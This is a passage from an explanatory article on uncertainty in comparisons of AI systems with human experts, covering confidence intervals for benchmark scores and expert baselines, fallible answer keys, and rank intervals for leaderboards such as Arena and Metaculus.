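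The selection also worked against the AI systems. Contributors tried candidate problems on several leading models beforehand, and those models solved none of the ten in the final set. This screening makes sense for a test of what AI can't yet do easily, but it means that the score of 6 out of 10 is for problems similar systems had already failed to solve. The score on unscreened problems might well have been higher.

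The number of problems the leading system solved was itself uncertain. The system, an earlier version of ProofCouncil, produced no answer to the sixth problem because of errors in OpenAI's service. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that its answer would otherwise have been essentially flawless, because ProofCouncil's main underlying model had solved that problem and ProofCouncil did at least as well as that model on every other one. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the score as "six or seven". Counting the problem as solved gives an interval from 40% to 89%, and leaving it out gives 35% to 88%.

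By contrast, disagreements among the referees did not affect ProofCouncil's score. They debated whether its answer to the eighth problem needed major revisions or deserved rejection, but either verdict counted as a failure.

AI has made rapid progress in mathematics since then. In August, OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open problems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, according to henry's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). In First Proof's October batch, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and each problem was solved by at least one system.

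The rise from six to nine would be poor evidence of progress by itself. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives it a two-sided p-value of 0.30. The problems had also changed, and wrong answers could now receive negative scores, so *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the two batches into one success rate. The open problems are stronger evidence because mathematicians had not solved them. One correct proof establishes that an AI system can solve such a problem, without a confidence interval. Estimating how often it succeeds would require knowing how many problems it tried and failed to solve.

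### What the sample represents

The width of an interval also depends on what the analyst treats as the sample. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) analysed this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They used the results of 15 models on 100 questions per subject, each asked with 100 variations of the prompt, or 570,000 answers per model. They compared every pair of models to find the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold.

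Treating each answer as a separate observation put the 15 models in a clear order. Using the 57 subject averages as the sample left the models' scores unchanged but increased the uncertainty, so that three models could each plausibly have ranked fourth. Using the 100 prompts as the sample gave a clear order again, even with only 57 prompts, so the number of observations did not explain the wider intervals. The gaps between models varied more from subject to subject than from prompt to prompt.

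As a rough example, suppose one model leads another by an average of 1 point across 57 subjects, and the lead varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 5 points. Treating the subjects as the sample gives a standard error of 5/√57, or about 0.7 points, so the lead could easily be chance. Treating all 570,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of only about 0.08 points if the models disagree on about a third of them, which makes the same lead look certain.

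The width of an interval depends on the population it assumes. The analysis of single answers supports a conclusion about those questions and prompts. A claim that one model knows more than another in general also covers subjects that MMLU leaves out, so it needs the wider interval. A claim about one subject can use only that subject's questions. In clinical knowledge, Neuhof and Benjamini could separate the models into several groups, but in virology they found almost no differences between them.

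Scores also depend on the kind of request. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) studied about 55,000 votes by people comparing AI answers. The estimated order of five models changed with prompt length, and for long prompts the data could no longer separate several of them. METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete similarly depend on which tasks METR chose.

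### Errors outside every interval

An interval calculated from the scores alone cannot account for leaked questions. If a model with a true score of 70% had memorised the answers to one question in five during training, it would score 76% (20 + 0.8 × 70), and that 6-point gain equals the invented model's entire lead over the experts. Adding more questions from the same leaked source would only narrow the interval around the inflated score. Testers have to look for leaks directly, for example by comparing the model's scores on old and newly written questions. First Proof tried to prevent leaks by using unpublished problems and barring contributors from discussing those problems with AI systems that might store the conversation.

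Unrepresentative tasks are harder to fix. First Proof's June problems had known proofs of at most eight pages. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but had no concrete proposal for testing AI on that work.

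## The uncertainty in the experts' score

The experts' score is also an estimate, and it is often less precise than the AI system's because people cost much more to test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human researchers on AI research tasks. One attempt by a human expert cost $9,123 on average, including salary, and one by the best model cost $282. Each model attempted every task six times, but only about three experts attempted each task.

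### Few people, many questions

To allow for the choice of both people and questions, statisticians split an expert's result on a question into four parts: the overall average, how far this expert is above or below other experts, how easy or hard the question is, and a remainder peculiar to that expert on that question. If P experts all answer the same Q questions, the variance of their average score is

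variance = V(people)/P + V(questions)/Q + V(remainder)/(P × Q)

where each V is the variance of one part. A longer test shrinks the second and third terms but leaves the first unchanged, because Q doesn't appear in it.

In the invented example, ten experts averaged 70% on 200 questions, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The variance of a single answer is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Suppose differences in question difficulty account for 0.10 of this. The standard error is then 2.4 points from differences between experts, 2.2 from question difficulty and 0.7 from the remaining variation in answers, which combine to 3.4. With 2,000 questions the total falls to 2.5 points, but even an unlimited number would leave 2.4, which only more experts can reduce.

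The first term matters only if the claim is about experts in general, such as "AI beats experts", rather than about the ten people tested. As with questions, the formula assumes a random sample, but volunteers from one city or employer may differ from the rest of the profession. METR's estimates of how long tasks take people have a similar weakness, since they depend on who was timed.

### The invented example, continued

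The naive reading left out the standard error of the experts' average, which is 8/√10, or 2.5 points. The model's 76% has a standard error of 3.0 points, so the standard error of the difference is

√( 3.0² + 2.5² ) = 3.9 points

and the 95% interval for the model's 6-point lead runs from −1.7 to 13.7. It includes zero, so the data no longer support "AI beats human experts". They do support a weaker claim. If the tester had fixed a margin of 5 points beforehand, the lower end of the 90% interval, −0.5, would be well above −5, and the model would count as not worse than the experts by more than the margin. Equivalence fails, because the upper end is 12.5.

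The calculation assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. This is safe for error from the choice of experts, which does not affect the model's answers. But the experts and the model answered the same questions, and the calculation ignores how those questions affected the experts' average. If questions that are hard for experts are no harder than others for the model, the standard error of the difference rises to about 4.5 points. If the model's results have a correlation of 0.5 with the difficulty for experts, much of the shared error cancels and the standard error is about 3.7 points. The two conclusions are the same in both cases, although the model's selection from a field of twenty still requires a separate correction.

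### Designs from radiology

Radiologists faced this problem long before language models. A comparison of two kinds of scan depends on which radiologists read the images and which patients were scanned. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several radiologists (the readers) interpret the same cases, usually with both kinds of scan, and the analysis treats both readers and cases as samples so that the result can apply to other radiologists and patients.

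Resampling is one way to do the analysis. A computer draws radiologists at random from those in the study, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the study had. It does the same for the cases, recalculates the difference between the methods, and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of these differences gives the standard error. If the computer resampled only the cases, the result would apply only to the radiologists who took part.

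These studies are especially efficient when they test the AI as an aid. Each radiologist reads cases with and without it, so differences in general skill cancel out and only differences in how much the aid helps remain. When a study compares the AI alone with radiologists, differences in their skill still add to the uncertainty.

Many comparisons include very few experts. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, tested three radiologists and several AI models on 500 chest X-rays. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive findings that are correct. For an enlarged heart, the radiologists averaged 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and Google's Gemini 3 scored 0.66. The standard error of the radiologists' average is 0.07/√3, or 0.04. With three people, the multiplier for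 a 95% interval is 4.3 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from 0.51 to 0.85, and allowing for the choice of X-rays would widen it.

An expert score based on many answers can still be very uncertain if the answers come from few people. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, collected 764 diagnoses from 21 physicians, of which 19.9% were correct. Treating the diagnoses as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points. But they aren't independent, because each physician completed about 36 of the same 56 cases. If the physicians' true abilities had a standard deviation of 8 points, and differences between cases made up about a third of the variance of a single diagnosis, the standard error would be about 3.7 points.

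### Average, crowd, team or best person

The human baseline also depends on how testers summarise the experts' scores. In the invented example, the model's 76% beats the average expert but would probably lose to the best of the ten. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 82% here. The model might also lose to a panel that decides by majority vote. If five experts are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right on 84% of questions. Real experts share many of their mistakes, so a real panel would gain less.

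A "best human" baseline rises with the number of people tested, even if they are all equally able. The best of 24 such people is expected to score about 1.95 standard deviations above their mean, purely by luck.

Benchmarks often mix different ways of summarizing human performance. On most of the SuperGLUE language tasks, the human score is a majority vote, usually of five people. But Declerck and colleagues point out that on WiC, a test of word meanings, it is an average of individual scores. On ForecastBench, the 2024 superforecaster baseline is the median of a crowd's forecasts.

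In *TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how foods taste, the human score to match depends on how many people's ratings are averaged. The panelists are untrained consumers, and the correct order of two products is the one given by the average of the other panelists' ratings. The median panelist agreed with this order on 65.0% of pairs, and the best model scored 66.1% on the same pairs. On a wider set of pairs, the model scored 68.3%, about as good as the averaged ratings of two people. The practical ceiling is about 82.5%, the consistency between two halves of the panel. The model therefore matches one typical taster but falls well short of a large panel.

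In 2025, the research group Epoch AI held a contest to find a human baseline for FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. About forty subject experts and strong mathematics undergraduates formed eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours to work on 23 problems and could use the internet. Most teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 5 of the 23, or about 22%.

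Epoch AI reported several versions of the human score. One counts a problem as solved if any of the eight teams solved it. Two others reweight the results to match the mix of difficulty in the full benchmark, which has fewer of the hardest problems.

| Summary of the human results | People | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 22% |
| Solved by at least one team | about 35% | 22% |
| Average team, reweighted | about 30% | about 37% |
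| Solved by at least one team, reweighted | 52% | about 37% |

The people lead in some rows and the model in others. The average slightly understates the people's ability, because no team had an expert in all four of the advanced subjects. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it overstates their ability, because it gives the people eight attempts and the model one. Epoch AI thought the fair figure for the contest problems was between 20% and 30%. The reweighted figures are doubtful, because o4-mini scored only 19% when Epoch AI ran it on the full benchmark.

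Twenty-three problems are too few to settle the comparison under any of these summaries. The Wilson interval for o4-mini's score runs from 10% to 42%, which contains both unweighted human figures. Every problem that o4-mini solved was also solved by at least one team, and the teams together solved three more. If each of those three had been equally likely to favor o4-mini or the teams, all three would favor the same side one time in four. There is also little evidence that some teams were better than others, because the scores of equally good teams could easily range from three to six problems by luck alone.

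With even FrontierMath's hardest tier now solved, AI models have passed all the human figures in the table.

TasteVal uses the best person's performance as its standard. In each of its eight AI research tasks, a person or model designs experiments, a separate AI coder runs them, and the person or model decides what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each person or model needed to reach a given result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

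The expert baseline is the best human attempt on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, but only about three tried each task, so the model was compared with the best of about three people, not the best of 24. The best of three equally able performers is expected to score about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, less than half the advantage of the best of 24. The baseline is still demanding, because the model's average across its runs had to compete with the luckiest or most able of the three experts. The result is therefore good evidence that Opus 5.5 is more efficient than a typical expert on such tasks, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with the best researchers in the field.

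The interval comes from resampling the tasks and the model's runs while keeping the experts' results on each task fixed. Luck in the experts' attempts still widens the interval indirectly, because it adds to the differences between tasks. The size of the lead also depends on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final results, ignoring computing time and measuring from a deliberately weak starting solution. On that measure, Opus 5.5 was 14% ahead, with an interval from 1% to 31%.

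*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, asks developers to justify summarising human scores with anything other than the mean or the measure used for the model. Without that rule, a developer could compute all four rows of a table like Epoch AI's and publish the most favourable one.

### Unequal conditions

Hospitals treat different patients, so statisticians use the patients' ages and illnesses to estimate how many deaths an average hospital would have had with the same patients, then compare that estimate with the actual number. When people and AI systems answer the same questions, their scores don't need this adjustment, but their working conditions may be very different. Time, tools, pay and choice of specialty all affect the human score.

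In Microsoft's study, physicians and AI systems tried to diagnose difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, starting from a short summary and asking for further details and test results. MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that has a language model simulate a panel of five doctors, reached 80% accuracy using OpenAI's o3, and 85.5% in its most accurate version. The physicians averaged 20%, and the best physician reached 41%.

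With a gap of 60 points, the conditions under which the physicians were tested matter more than the standard error. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other outside sources. This was reasonable, because the cases and their answers are published online, but doctors normally look things up and ask colleagues. All 21 physicians were generalists, who in practice might have referred many of these patients to specialists.

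League-table statisticians would try to estimate the score the physicians would have had under normal conditions. This study can't provide that estimate, because all the physicians were barred from using resources such as textbooks and colleagues. Access to these would have had to quadruple the physicians' accuracy to match the AI's. Future testers could measure the effect by using unpublished cases and randomly choosing which physicians may use their normal resources. The result supports the claim that MAI-DxO is much better on cases like those in the study than generalists working alone and from memory. Nori and colleagues call their physician figures a first approximation and ask whether the right comparison is with one doctor or a hospital's whole team.

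Sometimes the experts weren't trying to do well on a test. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) examines the data behind a well-known comparison of ChatGPT with physicians who answered questions on Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to be good or very good, compared with 22% of the physicians'. The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211, and one physician's entire answer to a worried patient was "The answer simply is no..". More raters or questions would have made the comparison more precise, but ChatGPT would still have been compared with quick, informal replies.

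Pay can have a similar effect. Declerck and colleagues found that people earned an average of $3.60 an hour for ReCoRD, a reading test within SuperGLUE, compared with $23.75 for several of the other tasks. They suggest that low pay may partly explain why the systems did so much better than people on ReCoRD.

Some test conditions favour the human participants. Epoch AI chose contest problems to suit the participants' knowledge, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid their experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. Other conditions in the same tests can put people at a disadvantage. The FrontierMath teams had under 12 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one. The net effect is hard to guess, so adjusting for it requires data from people working under more than one set of conditions.

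### Answer keys made by fallible experts

So far we have treated the answer key as correct, but in medicine and many other fields the key is a majority vote of experts, who often disagree. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and estimated that human researchers agree with its key 77% of the time. A model that scored 77% would therefore match a human researcher, though readers might think it still needed to improve a lot.

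Disagreement among experts also makes good and bad performers harder to tell apart. Elangovan and colleagues explain this with a biased coin. If three of five experts choose the answer that is counted as correct, a similar expert has about a 60% chance of matching it, while someone guessing at random on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance. On a test made up of such questions, an expert can score only 10 points higher than a guesser, and on a small test the two could easily get the same score.

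Their chest X-rays show the effect. Five radiologists made the answer key, and three others took the test. The table compares those three with Gemini 3 on two kinds of finding: an enlarged heart, and devices such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Finding and X-rays | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, all 500 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Enlarged heart, the 162 with a unanimous key | 0.70 | 0.35 |
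| Devices, the 50 with a 3–2 split | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Devices, the 345 with a unanimous key | 0.98 | 0.76 |

For enlarged hearts, the overall scores suggest that the model matched the radiologists, but its F1 score was 0.35 lower than theirs on the 162 X-rays where the answer key was unanimous. That gap is uncertain because only about six of those X-rays (3.7%) showed an enlarged heart, and a few mistakes on so few positive cases can change F1 a great deal. The radiologists were 98% accurate on these X-rays and the model 91%. For devices, the radiologists were 98% accurate and the model 72%. This is much stronger evidence, because almost half of the 345 X-rays were positive.

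Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately by how much the experts agreed, especially when the experts' own scores are low. This requires several expert opinions per question, which many benchmarks don't have. Cases on which the experts agree unanimously also tend to be clear, so results on them are weak evidence of how an AI system handles difficult patients.

An answer key made by people can also hide that an AI system is better than they are, because the system loses a point when it is right and the key is wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how to test whether a system outperforms people without knowing the true answers, using only how often people agree with one another and with the system.

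Their first step puts a ceiling on the people's accuracy. Two people who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If one person's being right makes it no less likely that the other is right, they are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. It follows, for a large group, that

average accuracy ≤ √( average agreement between pairs )

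If pairs of people agree on 81% of questions, their average accuracy can't be above 90%.

The second step sets a lower bound on the AI system's accuracy. Xu and colleagues assume that where the answer key is wrong, the system is more likely to give the true answer than to repeat the key's mistake. The system's true accuracy is then at least as high as its agreement with the key. If this lower bound is above the upper bound on the people's accuracy, the system is better than the average person.

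On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, pairs of annotators agreed about 77% of the time, which means their average accuracy was at most 88%. A 2020 language model agreed with the majority answer on 91.9% of the 10,000 questions, and Xu and colleagues were at least 99.9% confident that it was better than the average annotator. The gap was similar on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. The best model scored 97.1%, while the annotators' average accuracy was at most 93.9%. But SST-2 has only 1,821 questions, and the same method could guarantee only 62% confidence that the model was better.

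These figures depend on the assumption about the key's mistakes, which is doubtful for a model trained on labels from similar annotators. Such a model may have learned the annotators' errors along with their other habits, and would then agree with the key where the key is wrong. Xu and colleagues checked the assumption on two simple tasks, naming the most common colour or shape in computer-generated pictures, where they knew the true answers. The assumption held, but those models had little opportunity to pick up human mistakes. Xu and colleagues advise testers to obtain some true answers wherever they can and check the assumption on those.

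## Interval estimates for ranks

Errors in the scores of AI systems and experts also affect their rankings. When Metaculus ranked its professionals and bots individually in one table in spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. With other questions, the order would have been somewhat different. A rank interval is a confidence interval for a competitor's true position, the place it would hold if the test had unlimited questions of the same kind.

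### Surgeons, clinics and schools

In the mid-1990s there was still no simple way to put an interval around a rank, so Goldstein and Spiegelhalter used increasingly fast computers to simulate one. One of their examples was New York State's table of heart surgeons, which listed each surgeon's patient death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. Of the 17 surgeons they analysed, they could place only five with confidence in the upper or lower half. In one year, 46% of the state's surgeons had moved from one half of the table to the other. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought such movement inevitable when people perform about equally well, though critics saw it as a sign that the adjustment for illness was poor.

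Marshall and Spiegelhalter applied the method to 25,730 treatments at 52 British fertility clinics. For each clinic, a computer drew a possible true birth rate from a bell curve centred on the observed rate, with a width equal to the clinic's standard error. It ranked the 52 draws and repeated the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of a clinic's simulated ranks formed its rank interval.

They illustrate the method with three invented clinics that have success rates of 4%, 5% and 6% and 95% intervals of 3–5%, 3–7% and 3–10%. The third clinic ranked first in 70% of the draws, the second in 21% and the first in 9%. A table of only the three rates would put the third clinic first without showing its 30% chance of not being the best.

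For the real clinics, the rank intervals were wide, and they depended heavily on the number of treatments:

| Clinic | Treatments | Birth rate | What the rank interval supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withington | 147 | 4.9% (the lowest) | Not confidently in the bottom quarter |
| King's College | 1,453 | 8.6% | In the bottom quarter |
| Newham General | 68 | 13.0% | Anywhere from 3rd from the bottom to 3rd from the top |
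| Bourne Hall | 1,315 | 14.1% | 15th to 36th from the bottom |
| Southmead | 82 | 21.5% (sixth highest) | Not confidently in the top half |

Marshall and Spiegelhalter could confidently place five clinics in the top quarter but only one, King's College, in the bottom quarter, although several clinics had lower birth rates than King's College. They could place more clinics in the top or bottom half. All eighteen clinics with birth rates significantly above or below the national average had rank intervals that lay entirely within one half.

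Changes in rank were hard to interpret too. One Sheffield clinic dropped 22 places after its birth rate fell by 4.2 percentage points from one year to the next, a change that was not statistically significant. The 47 clinics with data for both years moved by up to 23 places, but the birth rate changed significantly at only two of them. Similarly, an AI model that falls from third to ninth between two editions of a leaderboard may be no worse than before.

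School league tables have the same problem. The government had published a 95% interval with each school's score, but newspapers ranked the schools without the intervals. Leckie and Goldstein (2011), in *Understanding Uncertainty in School League Tables*, simulated ranks for the 19 state secondary schools in Bristol and found that the school in tenth place could have been anywhere from fourth to sixteenth.

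### Why ranks are less certain than scores

A clinic's rank depends on the birth rates of all the other clinics as well as its own, so errors in their rates affect it too. Ranks are especially uncertain where many scores are close together. By the usual formula, Bourne Hall's birth rate has a fairly narrow interval, from about 12.2% to 16.0%. But 17 other clinics had rates in that range, so an error of a point or two could move Bourne Hall past many of them. In Bristol, the scores of the schools ranked ninth to sixteenth were within five points of one another, but most had intervals about 20 points wide.

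A competitor's rank can therefore be very uncertain even when its score is precise. The reverse also happens, because a competitor far ahead of the others keeps its rank even if its score is off by several points. Adding competitors of similar ability widens the rank intervals without changing the error in their scores, which is one reason ranks on crowded AI leaderboards are hard to determine.

### From pairwise tests to a rank interval

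Newer methods build the interval from direct comparisons. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, describe a version based on a 2013 theorem by the statistician Sture Holm. For one system, the steps are:

1. Compare the system with every competitor, using paired tests if they answered the same questions. Each pair gets two one-sided tests, one for whether the competitor is better and one for whether it is worse.
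2. Make the cut-off for significance stricter to allow for the number of tests. Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction, which limits the chance of even one false finding.
3. Count the competitors shown to be better and those shown to be worse.
4. Calculate the two ends of the interval:

best possible place = 1 + number shown to be better

worst possible place = number of systems − number shown to be worse

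Neuhof and Benjamini applied this to 45 models on Arena, using about 140,000 votes between pairs of AI answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked eighth. Three models were significantly better and 37 significantly worse, so its rank interval runs from 4th to 8th (45 − 37).

If three models really are better than the system, its true rank can't be higher than fourth. Competitors that the tests can't separate from the system may be better or worse than it, and the interval allows for both. The interval can therefore miss the true rank only if at least one test gives a false finding. Allowing a 2.5% chance of any false finding in each direction gives an interval that contains the true rank at least 95% of the time.

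The tests have to use the difference between two systems' scores rather than each score separately. As Avelar Menendez and colleagues explain, Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm showed in 2024 that rank intervals built from a separate interval for each system's score can be much wider than necessary.

### One system or the whole table

A 95% rank interval for one system is valid if the analyst chose that system before seeing the results. In a whole table of such intervals, some are likely to be wrong. With 52 clinics, for example, two or three intervals could miss the true rank if each has a 5% chance of doing so.

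Simultaneous intervals have a 95% chance of all being right. They are wider than an interval for a single system because the correction has to cover every pair in the table. With 20 systems, an interval for one system involves 19 competitors, and Holm's correction requires the first lead to be about 3.0 standard errors. Intervals for all 20 systems involve 380 one-sided tests, and the first lead has to be about 3.65 standard errors.

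An interval for a single system's rank suits a company that already uses a particular model and wants to know how that model ranks. Headlines, however, are mostly about whichever system came first, and nobody knew in advance which one that would be. Neuhof and Benjamini point out that only simultaneous intervals remain valid when the reader picks a system after seeing the ranking.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

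Many readers compare two systems by checking whether their 95% confidence intervals overlap, which is too strict a test for a single pair. If both scores are independent and have the same standard error s, their difference has a standard error of √2 × s, so it is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.8s. The intervals stop overlapping only when the difference exceeds 2 × 1.96 × s, or about 3.9s. A lead between 2.8s and 3.9s is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

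On Arena, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rating of 1,063.8, with an interval from 1,057.9 to 1,069.7. DeepSeek-R1, three places higher, had a rating of 1,076.5, with an interval from 1,069.3 to 1,083.8. The intervals overlap slightly, but if the ratings are treated as independent, the 12.7-point gap has a standard error of 4.8 and a p-value below 0.01. Someone comparing only these two models could reasonably conclude that DeepSeek-R1 was better.

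The rule is too lenient when applied to a whole table. Twenty systems form 190 pairs. If all twenty were equally good, each pair would have about a 0.6% chance of having intervals that don't overlap, so we would expect about one such pair by chance. The finding about DeepSeek-R1 also doesn't hold after allowing for the other 44 models on Arena, so DeepSeek-R1 isn't among the three models shown to be better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

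Goldstein and Spiegelhalter drew narrower intervals so that readers could compare two schools by eye. If the two intervals do not overlap, the schools differ significantly. When the standard errors are equal, these intervals extend 1.39 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. Even so, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in one set of English schools and colleges could not be separated, after adjustment for pupils' earlier exam results. The intervals suit a parent choosing between two local schools, but not a newspaper looking for the best school in the country.

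### Tied scores and the bootstrap

Another popular method is the bootstrap, which resamples the test questions and ranks the systems again on each new set. A system's interval is the middle 95% of its ranks. The method works well when the true scores are far apart but badly when some are equal.

Suppose that 100 models are equally good, so that each is tied for every place from 1 to 100. Diaa Al Mohamad and colleagues define the true rank in such cases as the whole set of tied places, and a valid interval has to contain all of them. Even if the bootstrap put each model in every place equally often, each would come first in only 1% of the draws. A 95% interval cuts off the lowest 2.5%, so it would start at third place and wrongly exclude first place for every model.

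In practice the bootstrap doesn't shuffle the ranks evenly, because it resamples from the observed scores. A model that was lucky on the original questions keeps its lead in most of the resampled sets, and an unlucky one stays near the bottom.

Neuhof and Benjamini measured the effect in simulations of 10 or 30 models with preset true scores. When some models were tied, the bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time on average, although the targets ranged from 90% to 98%. The intervals from pairwise tests contained them 98% of the time. Without ties, both methods exceeded their targets on average, at 98% for the bootstrap and 99.9% for the tests. The bootstrap did worse with more models. With 200 observations per model and a target of 95%, its intervals contained the true ranks about 77% of the time for 10 models and 57% for 30.

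Requiring the interval to contain every tied place is strict, but it suits claims about who is best. If ten models are equally good, an interval from 3rd to 10th for one of them wrongly rules it out of joint first place. Exact ties are unlikely between real models, but a milder form of the problem occurs when true scores are much closer together than the test can measure. The simulations for clinics and schools started from the observed scores, so their intervals, though wide, may still have been too narrow in the crowded middle of the table.

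### The top bot among the professionals

Metaculus' table of individuals covers the 99 questions that both professionals and bots could answer. It gives each participant's average peer score, which compares a forecaster with the others on the same questions. The highest-placed bot was GreeneiBot2, which does several news searches for each question and combines forecasts from several runs of language models. It came tenth, with an average of 20.49 and a 95% interval from 14.43 to 26.54.

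The published figures are enough to estimate its rank interval among the top 20. Working back from the 95% intervals gives a standard error of 3.05 for GreeneiBot2 and 3.24 for Pro A, the leading professional, who averaged 25.30. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√( 3.05² + 3.24² ) = 4.45

Pro A's lead of 4.81 points is therefore only 1.08 standard errors. The table lists this comparison and the others that come closest to distinguishing a competitor from the bot.

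| Competitor | Average minus GreeneiBot2's | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro A | 4.81 | 4.45 | 1.08 |
| Pro B | 3.57 | 4.29 | 0.83 |
| hypotrochoid-bot | −6.15 | 5.62 | −1.09 |
| mmBot | −6.64 | 5.26 | −1.26 |
| manticAI | −7.62 | 5.13 | −1.49 |

None of the 19 competitors is even 1.96 standard errors from the bot, let alone the 3.0 required after correction. No competitor is significantly better or worse than the bot, so its rank interval is 1st to 20th. Everyone else in the table has the same interval, because even the widest gap, between Pro A and manticAI, is 2.4 standard errors. That would be significant for a pair chosen in advance but isn't after correction.

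Treating the scores as independent probably makes the intervals too wide, because the participants answered mostly the same questions. A paired comparison would remove the error they share. With a correlation r between Pro A's and the bot's scores, the standard error of the difference becomes

√( 3.05² + 3.24² − 2r × 3.05 × 3.24 )

A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error of Pro A's lead from 4.45 to about 3.15, and the lead would be 1.5 standard errors. The correlation would have to be about 0.87 for the lead to reach 3.0 standard errors.

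The paired comparison between the professional and bot teams had a standard error of only 1.82, partly because combining forecasts had already removed some individual error. If the difference between Pro A and GreeneiBot2 were as steady, Pro A's lead would be 2.6 standard errors. That would be statistically significant in a single test planned in advance, but the bot's rank interval would still include first place. Paired tests might also show that some of the lower bots are worse than GreeneiBot2, which would raise the bottom of its rank interval from 20th place. Metaculus links to its data, so anyone could run these tests.

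The pattern looks more convincing than any one rank. If ten professionals and ten bots were equally good and their scores were independent, professionals would take all of the first nine places about once in 17,000 tables. But the scores are probably correlated. If the professionals made similar forecasts, one lucky run of events would raise most of their scores together, and the nine places would amount to far fewer than nine independent results.

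The pattern also depends on Metaculus ranking participants by total score, which prevents anyone from winning with a few lucky forecasts but favours those who answered more questions. The professionals answered nearly all of them. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 and came 15th, but its average score of 23.16 would have put it fifth, ahead of five of the nine professionals. Its interval, from 11.22 to 35.10, is the widest in the table.

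Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous than the individual table, since luck is more likely to put someone in the wrong place when more individuals are compared. The team of ten bots was nearly level with the professional team, trailing by 1.25 points, but that result is relevant only to users who can combine ten bots. For users who can run only one, the single-bot results are more relevant, and the top bot trailed the professional team by 4.5 points.

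### Rank intervals on AI leaderboards

Some AI rankings are much more certain. Among the 45 Arena models that Neuhof and Benjamini analysed, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rank interval containing only first place, because it was 44 rating points ahead of the next model. The seven models behind it could not be put in a clear order. Six could have been second, and most could have been anywhere from second to eighth. In the middle of the table, the model in 18th place could have been anywhere from 10th to 23rd. Newer models have since taken the top places.

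Arena publishes a "rank spread" for each model. For about half of the models, the spread was identical to Neuhof and Benjamini's interval, and for nearly all the others it was narrower, usually by one to three places. A reader who relied on Arena's spreads would have been slightly overconfident about some ranks but would have reached the same conclusion about the leader.

A clear rank can still reflect a trivial difference. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore suggest counting a competitor as better only if it leads by more than a set margin, much like the equivalence margin for parity claims. They had found a strict order among 15 models on MMLU by treating every answer as a separate observation. With a margin of 2 percentage points, many of the models' rank intervals overlapped.

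A model's rank can also depend on what people ask. Avelar Menendez and colleagues ranked ten models for different kinds of prompt, using the same collection of about 140,000 Arena votes. Each prompt had tags such as "code" or "creativity". The table gives the estimated ranks of two models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Kind of prompt | Grok-4 | Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 1 (1 to 1) | 10 (6 to 10) |
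| Problem solving | 9 (6 to 10) | 2 (1 to 8) |
| Complex coding, several tags | 10 (10 to 10) | 2 (1 to 3) |
| Creative tasks, several tags | 1 (1 to 1) | 9 (4 to 10) |

An overall rank for these two models would be little use to a programmer or a novelist. Most of the other differences were too uncertain to guide a choice. For problem solving, eight of the ten models had rank intervals that included first place, even Amazon's Nova Pro, whose estimated rank was eighth.

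The ranks call for some caution. Those for single tags are predictions from a statistical model that adds the effects of different tags, while real prompts usually have several. Each interval also has a 5% chance of missing the true rank. With ten models and ten tags there are 100 intervals, so about five could be wrong, and a reader who picks out the most striking ones is more likely to pick a mistake. Grok-4's swing from last place in complex coding to first in creative tasks is harder to dismiss, since two errors in opposite directions would be needed to produce it.

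### Predicting the rank on a new task

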